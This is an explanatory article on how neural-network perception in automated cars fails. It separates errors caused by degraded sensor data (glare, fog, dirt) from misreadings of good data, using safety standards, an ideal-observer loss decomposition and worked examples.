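# Perceptual errors in neural networks: degraded sensing and misread input

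## How a perception system works and where errors enter

Machine perception means using sensor data to work out what is around the machine, such as where the road runs, whether something is standing on it, and whether that thing is a person or a post. Most current systems rely mainly on a neural network for this. The network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to examples instead of setting by hand. A perceptual error is an output of the network that does not match the surroundings.

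Perceptual errors have two origins. Glare, dirt, weather or a failing part can spoil the data before they reach the network, so that they no longer contain the information it needs. The network can also give the wrong answer when the data are good enough. Both kinds of error can have the same outcome, such as a car that does not brake or a tumour that goes unreported. Accident investigators and standards bodies have described such errors in the most detail for automated driving.

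### From the street to the planner

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat steps off the kerb at dusk, 40 metres ahead of an automated car. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, so it will reach her in just under three seconds.

Light from the sky, the street lamps and the headlamps falls on her. The coat absorbs most of it and scatters the rest in all directions, and a tiny part enters the lens of the car's camera. Behind the lens is a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell collects electric charge for a few milliseconds, and the electronics turn the charge into a number. A signal processor then fills in the colours (each cell measures only red, green or blue), smooths out noise and compresses the range of brightness. Often it merges a short exposure with a long one, so that one image can show both a bright sky and a dark road. The finished image is the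 sensor record, the data that the sensor delivers to the network. If the exposure or the smoothing removed a detail, no later step can measure it again.

The network takes this array of numbers and returns a list of objects. The entry for the pedestrian might consist of the class "pedestrian", a rectangle around her in the image and a confidence of 0.87. A tracker, usually a separate piece of software, links the entries from one image to the next and estimates how she is moving. Many trackers don't report a new object until it has been detected in several images in a row, which suppresses flicker but adds a delay. At ten images a second, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and the car has moved another 2.8 metres. A prediction step then estimates where she will be in the next few seconds, and the planner computes whether to brake, steer or carry on.

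Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, call the result of all this a "world model". They note that the planner has to treat the model as true because it has nothing else to check it against. Even a flawless planning algorithm will therefore drive into a pedestrian who is missing from the model. The model is never exact, because the street changes while the system senses and computes, and because sensors have finite resolution. Molloy and McDermid therefore use the term "hazardous internal system state" only where the model differs significantly from the real world.

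### What camera, lidar and radar measure

A camera measures the brightness and colour of the light that arrives from each direction. Cameras are well suited to roads because signs, markings and traffic lights are designed for human eyes. They do not measure distance, so a child close by and an adult further off can fill the same pixels. Software can estimate depth from two cameras or from cues within one image, but Molloy and McDermid note that this takes a lot of computing, has limited accuracy and works best at short range. Cameras also do poorly in low light and in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas.

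Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance to an object is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light. For the pedestrian at 40 metres, the echo takes about 267 billionths of a second. A full scan produces a point cloud, which is a set of points in three dimensions. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works at night as well as by day. The point cloud contains no colour, so it does not show whether a traffic light is red or green. The points are also farther apart at greater distances. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, neighbouring points on the pedestrian are 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres. At 100 metres the gap is 35 centimetres, and one or two columns of points fall on a person half a metre wide. Fog and spray can also return echoes.

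Radar does the same with radio waves, which in cars usually have a wavelength of about four millimetres. The delay of the echo gives the distance, and the shift in its frequency gives the speed at which the object approaches or recedes. Radar works equally well in the dark, and fog and rain weaken it far less than they weaken light. Most automotive radars measure direction imprecisely, so they separate neighbouring objects poorly. Since a human body reflects much less radio energy than a vehicle, the echo from a parked van can hide the echo from a pedestrian beside it. The frequency shift measures only motion along the line of sight, so someone walking straight across the road ahead produces almost the same shift as the parked cars around her.

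No single one of these sensors covers everything a driving system needs, which is why most manufacturers fit several kinds and merge their outputs.

### Training and confidence

To train a network, developers collect sensor records and have people label them. For a pedestrian detector, annotators draw a rectangle around every person, car and cyclist and give each rectangle a class. The network then processes an image, and a loss function computes a single number that measures how far the output is from the labels. The training program shifts each of the network's adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more images many thousands of times.

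A common loss function for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, observe that developers designed such functions to reach high accuracy quickly, and that the functions don't account for safety requirements such as robustness. Unless someone adds a weighting, missing a pedestrian in the car's path adds no more to the loss than missing one on the far pavement. Safety engineers normally check software against an explicit specification of its function, but the learned part has none, because no one writes down what a pedestrian is.

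The confidence score comes from the last step of the network. Suppose the raw scores for one rectangle are 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "post" and 0 for "background". The usual conversion, the softmax function, is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the raw score of class i and the sum runs over all classes. It gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So the confidence is a share among the classes on offer, and the shares add up to one whatever is in the image. Whether 0.67 means anything as a probability is a matter of experience: the score is well calibrated if about 67 of 100 such answers turn out right.

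Modern networks tend to be overconfident, as Sämann and colleagues note, so their predictions are often correct less frequently than their confidence implies. Sometimes they assign high confidence to plainly false predictions. A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a fixed number before converting them to shares. With a divisor of 2, the pedestrian's share drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so the method adjusts the network's confidence but doesn't correct wrong answers.

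The score is least reliable on data unlike the training data. Where the training data contains few or no similar examples, the network's output is an unchecked extrapolation, but the softmax function still turns it into shares that add up to one. Unfamiliar weather, clothing or makes of car can be enough to make the score unreliable. Sämann and colleagues expect a network trained in European-looking cities to lose accuracy in Asia, and expect a new camera lens or mounting angle to have a similar effect on the same streets.

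They call this a lack of generalisation and distinguish it from a lack of robustness, by which they mean a loss of performance caused by disturbances in the input: dust, raindrops or squashed insects on the lens, or data packets lost on the way to the network. They count both as weaknesses of the network. That seems fair for a thin film of dust, through which the pedestrian is still recognisable, but not for a lens covered in mud, because no network could do better. Molloy and McDermid treat the quality of the input as a separate source of a learned model's uncertainty, alongside how well the model fits and whether it is used outside its intended scope.

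### Kinds of wrong output

A missed detection, or false negative, is an object in the scene that is missing from the list. If the object is a pedestrian, the planner treats that part of the road as free. A false detection, or false positive, is an entry with no real object behind it. It can trigger unnecessary emergency braking, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. A wrong class means that a real object is listed as something else. This can cause a wrong prediction of movement, because the system expects a post to stay still and a pedestrian to walk. Molloy and McDermid cite a wrong prediction of this kind as one factor in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Sämann and colleagues also count wrong sizes and positions, unreliable confidence and late outputs as errors.

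A detector discards every candidate detection whose confidence is below a threshold. Developers can raise the threshold to remove false detections, but the detector will then miss more real objects. Changing the threshold does not make the network better at telling correct detections from false ones.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) covers all of these with one definition. It describes a perception task as a function T that assigns the correct output T(x) to each input x. A component such as an object detector is another function, C, which should approximate T. A misperception is a frame (one input with its output) in which C(x) differs from T(x).

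Most misperceptions are harmless. It usually matters little if the system overlooks a distant car or misses an object in one frame among many good ones. Salay and colleagues therefore look for patterns of misperception, such as missing an object within 20 metres of the car in at least 30% of a drive's frames. They then ask which patterns would cause a crash in a given situation, for example a left turn across oncoming traffic.

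The definition covers every wrong output, whatever its cause. It also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, which is reasonable for a clear image. But if glare has turned the whole image white, the road could be empty or have a pedestrian on it, and no function of the image alone can be right in both cases. Salay and colleagues do treat camera failure separately. They say that where the camera can fail, the safety argument has to account for crashes caused by that failure as well as those caused by the detector.

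### The vocabulary of the standards

Two standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supply most of the terms that car engineers use for such problems. The older, ISO 26262, covers things that break or were built wrongly. It defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary for automated driving, adds that faults may be permanent, intermittent or transient. An error is a difference between a value the system computed or measured and the correct value. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour, permanently or briefly, because of a fault.

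A cracked solder joint in the camera, for example, is a fault. The rows of zeros it leaves in the image are an error, and when the camera stops delivering usable images, that is a failure of the camera. According to part 10 of the standard (ISO, 2018), the chain starts again one level up, where a component's failure is a fault of the larger system. Writers on neural networks use the words more loosely. For Sämann and colleagues, an error is any measurable malfunction of the network, and a failure is a malfunction of the whole driving system, such as needless braking.

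A network that misses a pedestrian in a clear image does not fit this chain well, because no part has broken and the software runs as its developers built it. ISO 26262 does not cover such cases, since it does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed. Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) stress in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* that vehicles can still get into danger when sensors and algorithms misread a situation, even if every component is free of faults.

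ISO 21448 is meant to close that gap. In it ISO (2022) defines three terms that matter for perception:

- A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour once something activates it. An uncommon road sign that the developers left out of the specification is an example of the gap, and the limited range of a sensor is an example of the limit.
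- A triggering condition is the specific circumstance of a driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. In ISO's example an emergency braking system on a motorway takes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The trigger is whatever in that scene led to the mistake.
- The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the developers designed the system. It includes places, times and weather, and also the state of the car itself, such as its speed and what its sensors can do. A driver who switches the system on outside this domain is misusing it, but where developers could reasonably foresee the misuse they still have to consider it.

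ISO concedes that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults of design, but it keeps them apart because they call for different measures. The two standards therefore separate broken systems from intact ones, rather than sensor errors from network errors. In the road-sign example, ISO gives "low accuracy of perception or misclassification by algorithm" as possible insufficiencies, without elaborating. A working camera blinded by low sun and a network that misreads a perfect image both come under ISO 21448. FAME's *Operational safety* (2025) comes somewhat closer to separating the two cases by listing missed detections as one source of hazard and disturbances such as fog, rain and sunlight as another. In October 2025, ISO marked the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 for revision.

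### Two missed pedestrians

When a car approaches a crossing with the sun low and straight ahead, the glare can saturate part of the camera sensor, so that every pixel around the crossing has the same maximum value. A woman walking through this area would not change the pixel values, so the network would detect no pedestrian and the car would drive on.

In another scene at the same crossing, it is noon under an even grey sky and the image is sharp. A man is crossing with a large sheet of plywood under his arm. It hides him from the shoulders to the knees, but his head and lower legs are visible, and anyone looking at the image would spot him. The training data contained very few people carrying anything so large. The network gives "pedestrian" a confidence of 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the detector drops the entry. The planner receives the same list as in the first scene,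 and the car again drives on.

Unlike the man's case, which is a misreading, the woman's is a case of degraded sensing. More training would not help the network detect her, because the image now looks the same whether or not anyone is on the crossing. If the network learned to report a pedestrian in that white patch, it would report one in every similar patch, and the car would brake whenever glare from the sun produced one. Engineers have to change the network's input by adding a lens hood, a camera chip that handles a wider range of brightness, or a second sensor that does not depend on daylight. If they can't, they can program the car to slow down when it detects that its camera is blinded.

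The image already showed the man clearly enough, so the developers need to change how the network uses it rather than fit a better camera. They need labelled pictures of people with boards, boxes and ladders, and perhaps a loss function that puts more weight on anyone in the path of the car. Afterwards they have to test whether the improvement carries over to people behind prams and umbrellas, or is limited to objects like those in the new pictures.

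## Defining the two kinds of error

The man with the plywood and the woman in the glare both went undetected, but only his image contained enough information for someone to find him. That comparison relies on an imagined reader of the images, which vision scientists call an ideal observer. *The Brightness of Colour*, a study of colour vision, describes it as a theoretical model that performs a task as well as the available information allows.

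Researchers use ideal observers to find where eyesight loses accuracy. The optics of the eye blur the light, the light-sensitive cells sample it at separate points, and their signals are noisy. Even an ideal observer that has only those signals will make some mistakes because of the signals themselves. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that this approach separates the limits of the eye's first record from inefficiencies in later processing. The same approach works for a camera and a neural network.

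### A test for single errors

A network has misread its input if it gives a wrong output when an ideal observer with the same sensor record would have been right. The error comes from degraded sensing if the ideal observer would have been wrong with that record but right with the one the same sensor would have delivered from the same scene in normal conditions. In other cases, the ideal observer would have been wrong with either record, because even a healthy sensor in good conditions would not have captured enough information. For example, a pedestrian 300 metres away may cover two pixels of a perfect image, or may be hidden behind a parked van.

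The ideal observer can use everything in the record, including patterns too faint for a human to see, and knows how often records of this kind go with each answer. It cannot use any other knowledge, such as a resident's memory that children play behind that van. If the network receives a sequence of images, the whole sequence is the record, and it may show a child walking behind the van a second earlier.

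Many records favour one answer without proving it. The ideal observer then chooses the most probable answer and is sometimes wrong. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) sets out the standard proof that no classifier using the same features has a lower error rate. But an ideal observer can also be right by luck, so the test classifies a single error only roughly. The average error over many scenes can be divided exactly between the two kinds if it is measured by scoring the network's probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers.

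### Splitting the loss

The score is the cross-entropy loss from training, with logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit. A network that gives the truth a probability of one half loses one bit, and at one quarter it loses two. The average loss splits into three parts:

E[−log₂ q(Y|S′)] = H(Y|S) + [I(Y;S) − I(Y;S′)] + E[KL(p(Y|S′) ‖ q(Y|S′))]

- Y is the truth about the scene, for example "pedestrian" or "post".
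- S is the normal record. S′ is the degraded record, which is the one the network receives.
- p(Y|S′) stands for the true probabilities. Among all scenes that produce the record S′, it is the share in which each answer is correct.
- q(Y|S′) stands for the probabilities that the network gives.
- E is the average over all scenes.
- H(Y|S), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about Y that remains after a perfect reading of S. It is zero if the normal record always determines the answer.
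- I(Y;S), the mutual information, is the amount by which S reduces the uncertainty about Y. I(Y;S′) is the same quantity for the degraded record.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using q when p is correct. For a single record it equals Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)), summed over the possible answers, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree.

H(Y|S) is the loss from insufficient records, the term in square brackets is the information lost to degradation, and the last term is the loss from misreading.

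For a single record, the expected loss is −Σ p log₂ q, which equals −Σ p log₂ p plus Σ p log₂(p/q). The first sum is the entropy of the true probabilities and the second is the divergence. Averaged over all records, they give H(Y|S′) + E[KL]. By the definition of mutual information, H(Y|S′) = H(Y) − I(Y;S′) and H(Y) = H(Y|S) + I(Y;S), and substituting these gives the formula. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) derive the step from loss to entropy plus divergence as a special case of a rule for any loss function, under which a predictor's expected score is the dispersion of the data plus the discrepancy between the predictor and the data. Introducing the normal record S splits the dispersion further, into H(Y|S) and I(Y;S) − I(Y;S′).

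Reading the square bracket as a loss assumes that S′ depends on Y only through S. That is, once the normal record is known, learning whether the figure is a pedestrian or a post must not help predict the degraded record. The data-processing inequality then guarantees that I(Y;S′) is no larger than I(Y;S). Blur and lossy compression of a finished image meet the assumption exactly, but fog meets it only approximately. If people stay at home on foggy days, the fog itself is evidence that the road is empty. Fog can also make the beam of a cyclist's lamp visible before the cyclist comes round the corner, when a clear image would show no beam. In such cases the equation still holds, but the bracket can be negative.

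The definition also depends on what counts as normal. A dark image at night counts as degraded if the reference is dry daylight, but the same darkness belongs to H(Y|S) if the reference is an ordinary night with street lamps. This choice moves bits between the first two terms but doesn't change misreading, because the last term contains only S′.

An input can be distorted without losing information. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) points out that any reversible transformation leaves the lowest achievable error rate unchanged. If a mechanic mounts a camera upside down, the network may fail on almost every image. An ideal observer would turn the image round, so the lowest achievable loss stays the same and the whole increase in the network's loss is misreading.

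The formula requires a list of answers that includes the true one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which many datasets lack and a detector would generally classify as pedestrians. If the true answer is "scooter rider" and the network has no such class, q is zero for that answer and the loss is infinite.

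### Two networks with the same loss

A hundred foggy scenes might all produce the same record, a blurred upright shape at the side of the road. In 80 of them the shape is a pedestrian, and in 20 it is a post. In clear air the camera would have shown which it was, so H(Y|S) is zero. An ideal observer who has only the foggy record assigns a probability of 0.8 to "pedestrian" and 0.2 to "post". The network assigns 0.95 and 0.05.

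The information lost to fog is the entropy of the true probabilities:

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

The misreading is the divergence between the true probabilities and the network's:

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.05) = −0.20 + 0.40 = 0.20 bits

They add up to 0.92 bits. A direct calculation gives the same average, since the network's loss is 0.07 bits on each of the 80 pedestrians and 4.32 bits on each of the 20 posts.

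Another network sees the same figures in clear air but assigns the correct answer a probability of only 0.53 each time. Its loss is log₂(1/0.53), again about 0.92 bits. Since the clear record determines the answer, all of this loss comes from misreading. The two networks have about the same average loss, but better training could remove at most 0.20 bits from the one in fog and all 0.92 bits from the one in clear air.

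If error is measured by counting wrong labels, the fog example contains no misreading. With a threshold of 0.5, both the network and the ideal observer label all hundred shapes "pedestrian" and are wrong about the 20 posts. The network's overconfidence still matters to a planner that uses the probabilities. Suppose the classes were swapped, so that only 20 of the hundred shapes were pedestrians and the network gave each shape a 0.05 probability of being one. A planner that slows down when this probability exceeds 0.1 would not slow down, although it would if it used the ideal observer's probability of 0.2.

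### How fog adds misreading

The drop in a network's performance when fog comes down can include misreading as well as degraded sensing. Suppose the network in the foggy example assigns the truth a probability of 0.99 in clear air, where its loss is 0.01 bits. Fog then raises the loss by 0.91 bits. Of this increase, 0.72 bits are lost information, and the other 0.19 arise because the network reads foggy images less well than clear ones. It learned from clear images, so its outputs on foggy ones are extrapolations. These outputs are too confident, which is consistent with the observation in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) that the overconfidence of modern networks can become more visible on corrupted images.

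Training on distorted images shows how large this part can be. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) compared people and networks on clean photographs and on photographs with added noise or blur. The two were almost equally accurate on clean photographs, but people did far better on distorted ones than networks trained only on clean images. After further training on distorted images, the networks came close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion, though people stayed ahead at the heaviest. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each type of distortion, and each network beat human observers by a wide margin on the type it was trained on.

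Retraining does not change the test images, so the information that the retrained networks used was already there, and the earlier networks had misread it. The improvement was narrow. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on uniform noise and tested it on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, its accuracy was close to chance. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better on uniform noise. On a real street, however, thick fog may remove much more of the information about a distant pedestrian than artificial noise removes from a photograph.

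Fog can reduce misreading too. If a network always assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.53 in clear air, its loss is 0.92 bits, all from misreading. If pedestrians and posts are equally likely, thick fog makes them look the same, and the network assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.53 every time, its loss rises only to 1.00 bits. The fog now accounts for a full bit and misreading for only 0.003 bits, because 0.53 is close to 0.5, the right probability when the record is the same for both.

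### Where the uncertainty comes from

The formula doesn't show what makes each term large, but *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven sources of perceptual uncertainty. It describes perception as two steps. A sensor turns the real situation into data, and an algorithm then turns the data into a description of the situation.

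Two of the sources arise in the first step and determine how much information the record contains. The first is the situation, where distance, occlusion, poor light and clutter limit what anyone could observe. The second is the sensor, whose range, resolution, noise, calibration and placement limit it further. Czarnecki and Salay put darkness and distance under one heading, so their list does not separate an insufficient record from a degraded one.

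Four other factors mainly add to misreading: situations missing from training and testing, labeling mistakes, uncertainty about what the model has learned, and differences between training and operation. Some of these start in sensing. Annotators disagree about labels partly because the image doesn't show enough, and a network trained on their wrong guesses may later misread good images. A camera at a slightly different angle from the one used in training may provide just as much information, but in a form that was absent from the training data.

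The remaining source is the concept itself. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person on the road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle. Someone with one foot on a scooter and one on the ground is hard to classify under this definition. Until developers settle such cases, neither Y nor any term of the formula has a definite value.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The distinction between degraded sensing and misreading looks much like a well-known one in machine learning, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, such as sensor noise, which more data would not reduce. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters, which enough data can remove. It seems natural to match degraded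 sensing with the aleatoric kind and misreading with the epistemic kind.

Kendall and Gal estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty from the network. For aleatoric uncertainty in a task such as judging distance, they train the network to output a variance σ² with each estimate. The loss divides the squared error by σ² and adds a penalty for large σ², so the network learns to output a high variance where its errors tend to be large. For epistemic uncertainty, they run the network 50 times on the same image, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time, and measure how much the answers vary.

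Kendall and Gal trained a network to label the parts of street scenes and then tested it on indoor scenes. The epistemic measure rose from 1.36 to 11.8 (in thousandths), as one would hope with such unfamiliar images. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training data. Their distance estimates support this, since aleatoric uncertainty changed only from 0.485 to 0.461, but in the labelling task it more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. The indoor images may have been inherently harder to label, but a simpler explanation is that the network also produces the noise estimate, so that estimate is an extrapolation too when the images are unfamiliar.

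The most important difference between the two pairs of terms is that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as practitioners measure them, describe a network's own state of belief, while degraded sensing and misreading compare its output with the facts. In the foggy example, the network gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, which have an entropy of only 0.29 bits, but its real loss is 0.92. The network that gives 0.53 in clear air has an entropy of almost one bit, although its record is perfect. Someone judging by entropy would suspect the sensor in the wrong case. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn against this confusion. They treat a model's uncertainty, its predictive performance and the dispersion of the data as separate quantities, and insist on checking a model against something outside it.

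They also find that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several quantities that coincide only in special cases. They consider the two terms too simple for everything people want them to express and recommend giving them up. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the terms but reports doubts in recent work about whether anyone can cleanly separate the two in large models.

The phrase "enough data" is another difficulty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions, analogous to clear weather and fog. A hidden coin toss determines the correct answer in fog but has no effect in clear weather. All the training data comes from clear weather. Collecting more of it leaves the uncertainty about the answer in fog at exactly one bit, while a single foggy example removes that uncertainty. This bit is epistemic by the usual mathematical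 measure but not by the usual definition, because more training data of the same kind never reduces it. Young therefore adds a third class for uncertainty that only data from a different source can remove.

The construction is extreme, because real images of pedestrians in sunshine do help a network recognise pedestrians in mist. It still shows how a network can fail in fog that is missing from its training data, and why another million sunny images may not help. Young also shows that when a small fraction of the data does come from the other region, the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. If one image in 100,000 shows dense fog, a set of 10,000 images will probably contain none.

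A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much their answers differ. Young proves that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same, and that under another training method it mostly reflects the networks' random starting weights. Five networks that agree about a shape in the fog may all be misreading it in the same way.

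Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric also depends on the model. A coin toss is the standard example of chance, but someone who knew the coin's exact position and speed could predict the result better than by guessing. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the two kinds are only distinct within a chosen model. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) gives the example of two classes that overlap when plotted along one feature. Adding a second feature separates them, which lowers the aleatoric uncertainty, but it also spreads the examples farther apart, which raises the epistemic uncertainty. Adding a lidar to a camera could have the same effect. The number of insufficient records would fall, but the network would have to learn a larger range of inputs. The counterfactual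 definition is also relative, but explicitly to a particular sensor record.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Car safety standards use a different distinction, between faults (ISO 26262) and functional insufficiencies (ISO 21448). Either can cause errors in the sensor's record or in the network's interpretation of it.

| | Degraded sensing | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault** | Cracked lens | Corrupted weights |
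| **Functional insufficiency** | Fog | Unfamiliar object |

A cracked lens scatters light across the image and hides what lies behind the crack. Fog has a similar effect even when the camera is intact. If a memory error changes some of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers), the camera still delivers a perfect image, which an ideal observer would read correctly. The error is therefore a misreading, although new training images would not fix it. The car needs memory that detects and corrects memory errors. As an example of an unfamiliar object, Abrecht and colleagues describe a new type of road sign that requires drivers to stop. Nothing is broken and the sign is in plain view, but the network has never trained on anything like it.

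An insufficient record would need its own column, with an entry only in the lower row, because by definition it comes from a healthy sensor.

Engineers have long modeled the upper row as a chain from fault to error to failure. Gansch and Adee, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, treat performance limitations as a separate type of threat, caused by a lack of knowledge. The columns have received less attention. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) report in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks. They use the term "DNN insufficiency" for a harmful property of a trained network that is inherent to the technology. The term covers the unfamiliar object but not the corrupted weights, which result from hardware faults.

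The row affects how closely anyone examines a component. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard is that perception wrongly classes a road as suitable. Under ISO 26262, they rated the feature QM ("quality management"), meaning the standard sets no special safety requirements for it. Under ISO 21448, they found that the same event could cause severe injuries and was not simple for a driver to control, so the standard required further risk assessment. Neither analysis depends on the column, which separates cases where, for example, spray hid the lane markings from cases where the network misread clear markings. Engineers would still need to find out which had happened before choosing a remedy.

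### An observer that nobody has

These definitions are hard to apply outside the laboratory because they rely on an ideal observer. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* lists what it takes to build one: the probability of each stimulus, the probability of each measurement given the stimulus, and the penalty for each mistake. When people judge simple patterns on a screen in a laboratory, the experimenter knows these quantities or can estimate them. *Why are the batteries in the microwave?*, a study of how people search for objects, limits comparisons with an ideal observer to cases where researchers can measure the relevant properties of the stimulus. For an image of a street, with millions of pixels, no one can write down p(Y|S′).

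The true probabilities also depend on which scenes one includes. Suppose a pedestrian is four times as likely as a post to produce a certain grey shape. Where pedestrians and posts are equally common, the probability that the shape is a pedestrian is 0.8. On a road with nine posts to every pedestrian, it is 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, and the ideal observer answers "post". One must therefore specify the population of scenes before judging whether the record held "enough information". For a car, the obvious starting point is the operational design domain and how often each kind of scene occurs in it.

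The objection rules out exact figures for real images, but the figures can still be bounded. No reader, human or machine, can have a lower average loss than the ideal observer. So if another reader has a lower average loss than the network on the same records, the network loses at least the difference to misreading. Suppose a second network, trained on fog, has a loss of 0.75 bits in the foggy example, where the first has 0.92. Even if the true probabilities are unknown, the first network must lose at least 0.17 bits to misreading, and insufficient records and fog together must account for at most 0.75. The correct figures are 0.20 and 0.72.

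The other reader can be a person, a larger network or one with more suitable training. Its success shows that the record contains the necessary information only if the answer came from the record. A large model trained on the test images might answer from memory, and a person who knows the street might guess well. Failure is much weaker evidence that the information is missing. The specialised networks that beat human observers on noisy photographs used information that people could not, so a person's failure to find a pedestrian doesn't show that the image lacks the information needed to find her.

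Pairs of images offer another substitute. *ACDC* (2021) pairs each driving image taken in bad conditions with a view of the same place in normal conditions. Annotators use the normal view to label parts of the bad image that they could not otherwise make out, and they mark those parts as invalid. Since a moving car won't be in the same place in both views, they also consult the video from which the bad image came. The resulting map shows where a human can't recognize the content from the bad image alone. A network that mislabels a valid region has misread it, but the cause of an error in an invalid region is uncertain, because the image may still contain information that the annotators couldn't detect.

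Proving that a record lacks the answer requires evidence from the physics of the sensor, such as the saturated pixels that hid the woman in the glare.

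## Errors from degraded sensing

Sensors can lose information in the air in front of them, at the lens, on the chip or in their own electronics. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the causes into five categories that apply to cameras, lidars and radars alike:

- Hardware faults are worn, broken or overheated parts inside the sensor.
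- Environmental faults come from outside, for example from weather, sunlight, dirt or the signals of other sensors.
- Calibration faults are wrong or outdated values for where the sensor points and how it forms its image.
- Software faults are errors in the sensor's own firmware and signal processing.
- Synergistic faults arise when several different causes act at once and their effects do more than add up.

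Possenti and colleagues use "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does. Their hardware, calibration and software faults meet that standard's definition, while their environmental faults correspond to the performance limits and triggering conditions of ISO 21448. All five kinds of fault occur before the network receives the data, but not all of them remove information. If the information survives, an ideal observer would still give the right answer, so the network's error is a misreading even though a sensor fault triggered it.

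### Glare, fog and dirt

Each cell of a camera chip can hold only a limited electric charge. If sunlight fills a cell before the exposure ends, further light has no effect and the cell outputs its maximum value. This effect, called saturation, hid the woman on the crossing. The camera can shorten the exposure so that fewer cells fill, but then the shaded parts of the street produce so little charge that noise hides the detail.

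Glare also degrades the image outside the saturated patch. Sunlight scatters off the windscreen and the surfaces inside the lens, spreading a faint veil of stray light over the rest of the image. Photons free electrons in each cell at random moments, so the count in a cell that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. If a road surface yields 400 electrons per cell and a dark coat yields 300, the difference of 100 is five times the random variation of about 20. If the veil adds 8,000 electrons to each cell, the difference is still 100 but the variation rises to about 92, and one cell is no longer enough to distinguish coat from road. An ideal observer could still distinguish them by averaging over the many cells that the coat covers, but averaging doesn't help where the cells are saturated.

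Fog droplets scatter light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it. The scattered daylight brightens the pedestrian and the road directly behind her by about the same amount, so it cancels out in the difference between them. What remains of that difference falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

Here C₀ is the difference in brightness in clear air, d is the distance, and β is the extinction coefficient, which is larger in denser fog. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. For the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the fraction of contrast that remains is e^(−1.2), or 0.30. If her coat was 60 brightness levels darker than the road in clear air, it is 18 levels darker in the fog, provided the camera's numbers are proportional to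 the light. At 80 metres, the difference is about 5 levels, which a network trained on clear images may well miss.

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the attenuation exponent doubles. In the same fog, the echo from 40 metres has 9% of its clear-air strength and the echo from 80 metres less than 1%. The droplets also reflect the pulse, mostly in the first few metres, and the lidar may record these echoes as points in mid-air. Other lidars nearby can also add false points. According to Possenti and colleagues, the layer of water on wet asphalt absorbs the laser light, so the road surface is missing from the point cloud.

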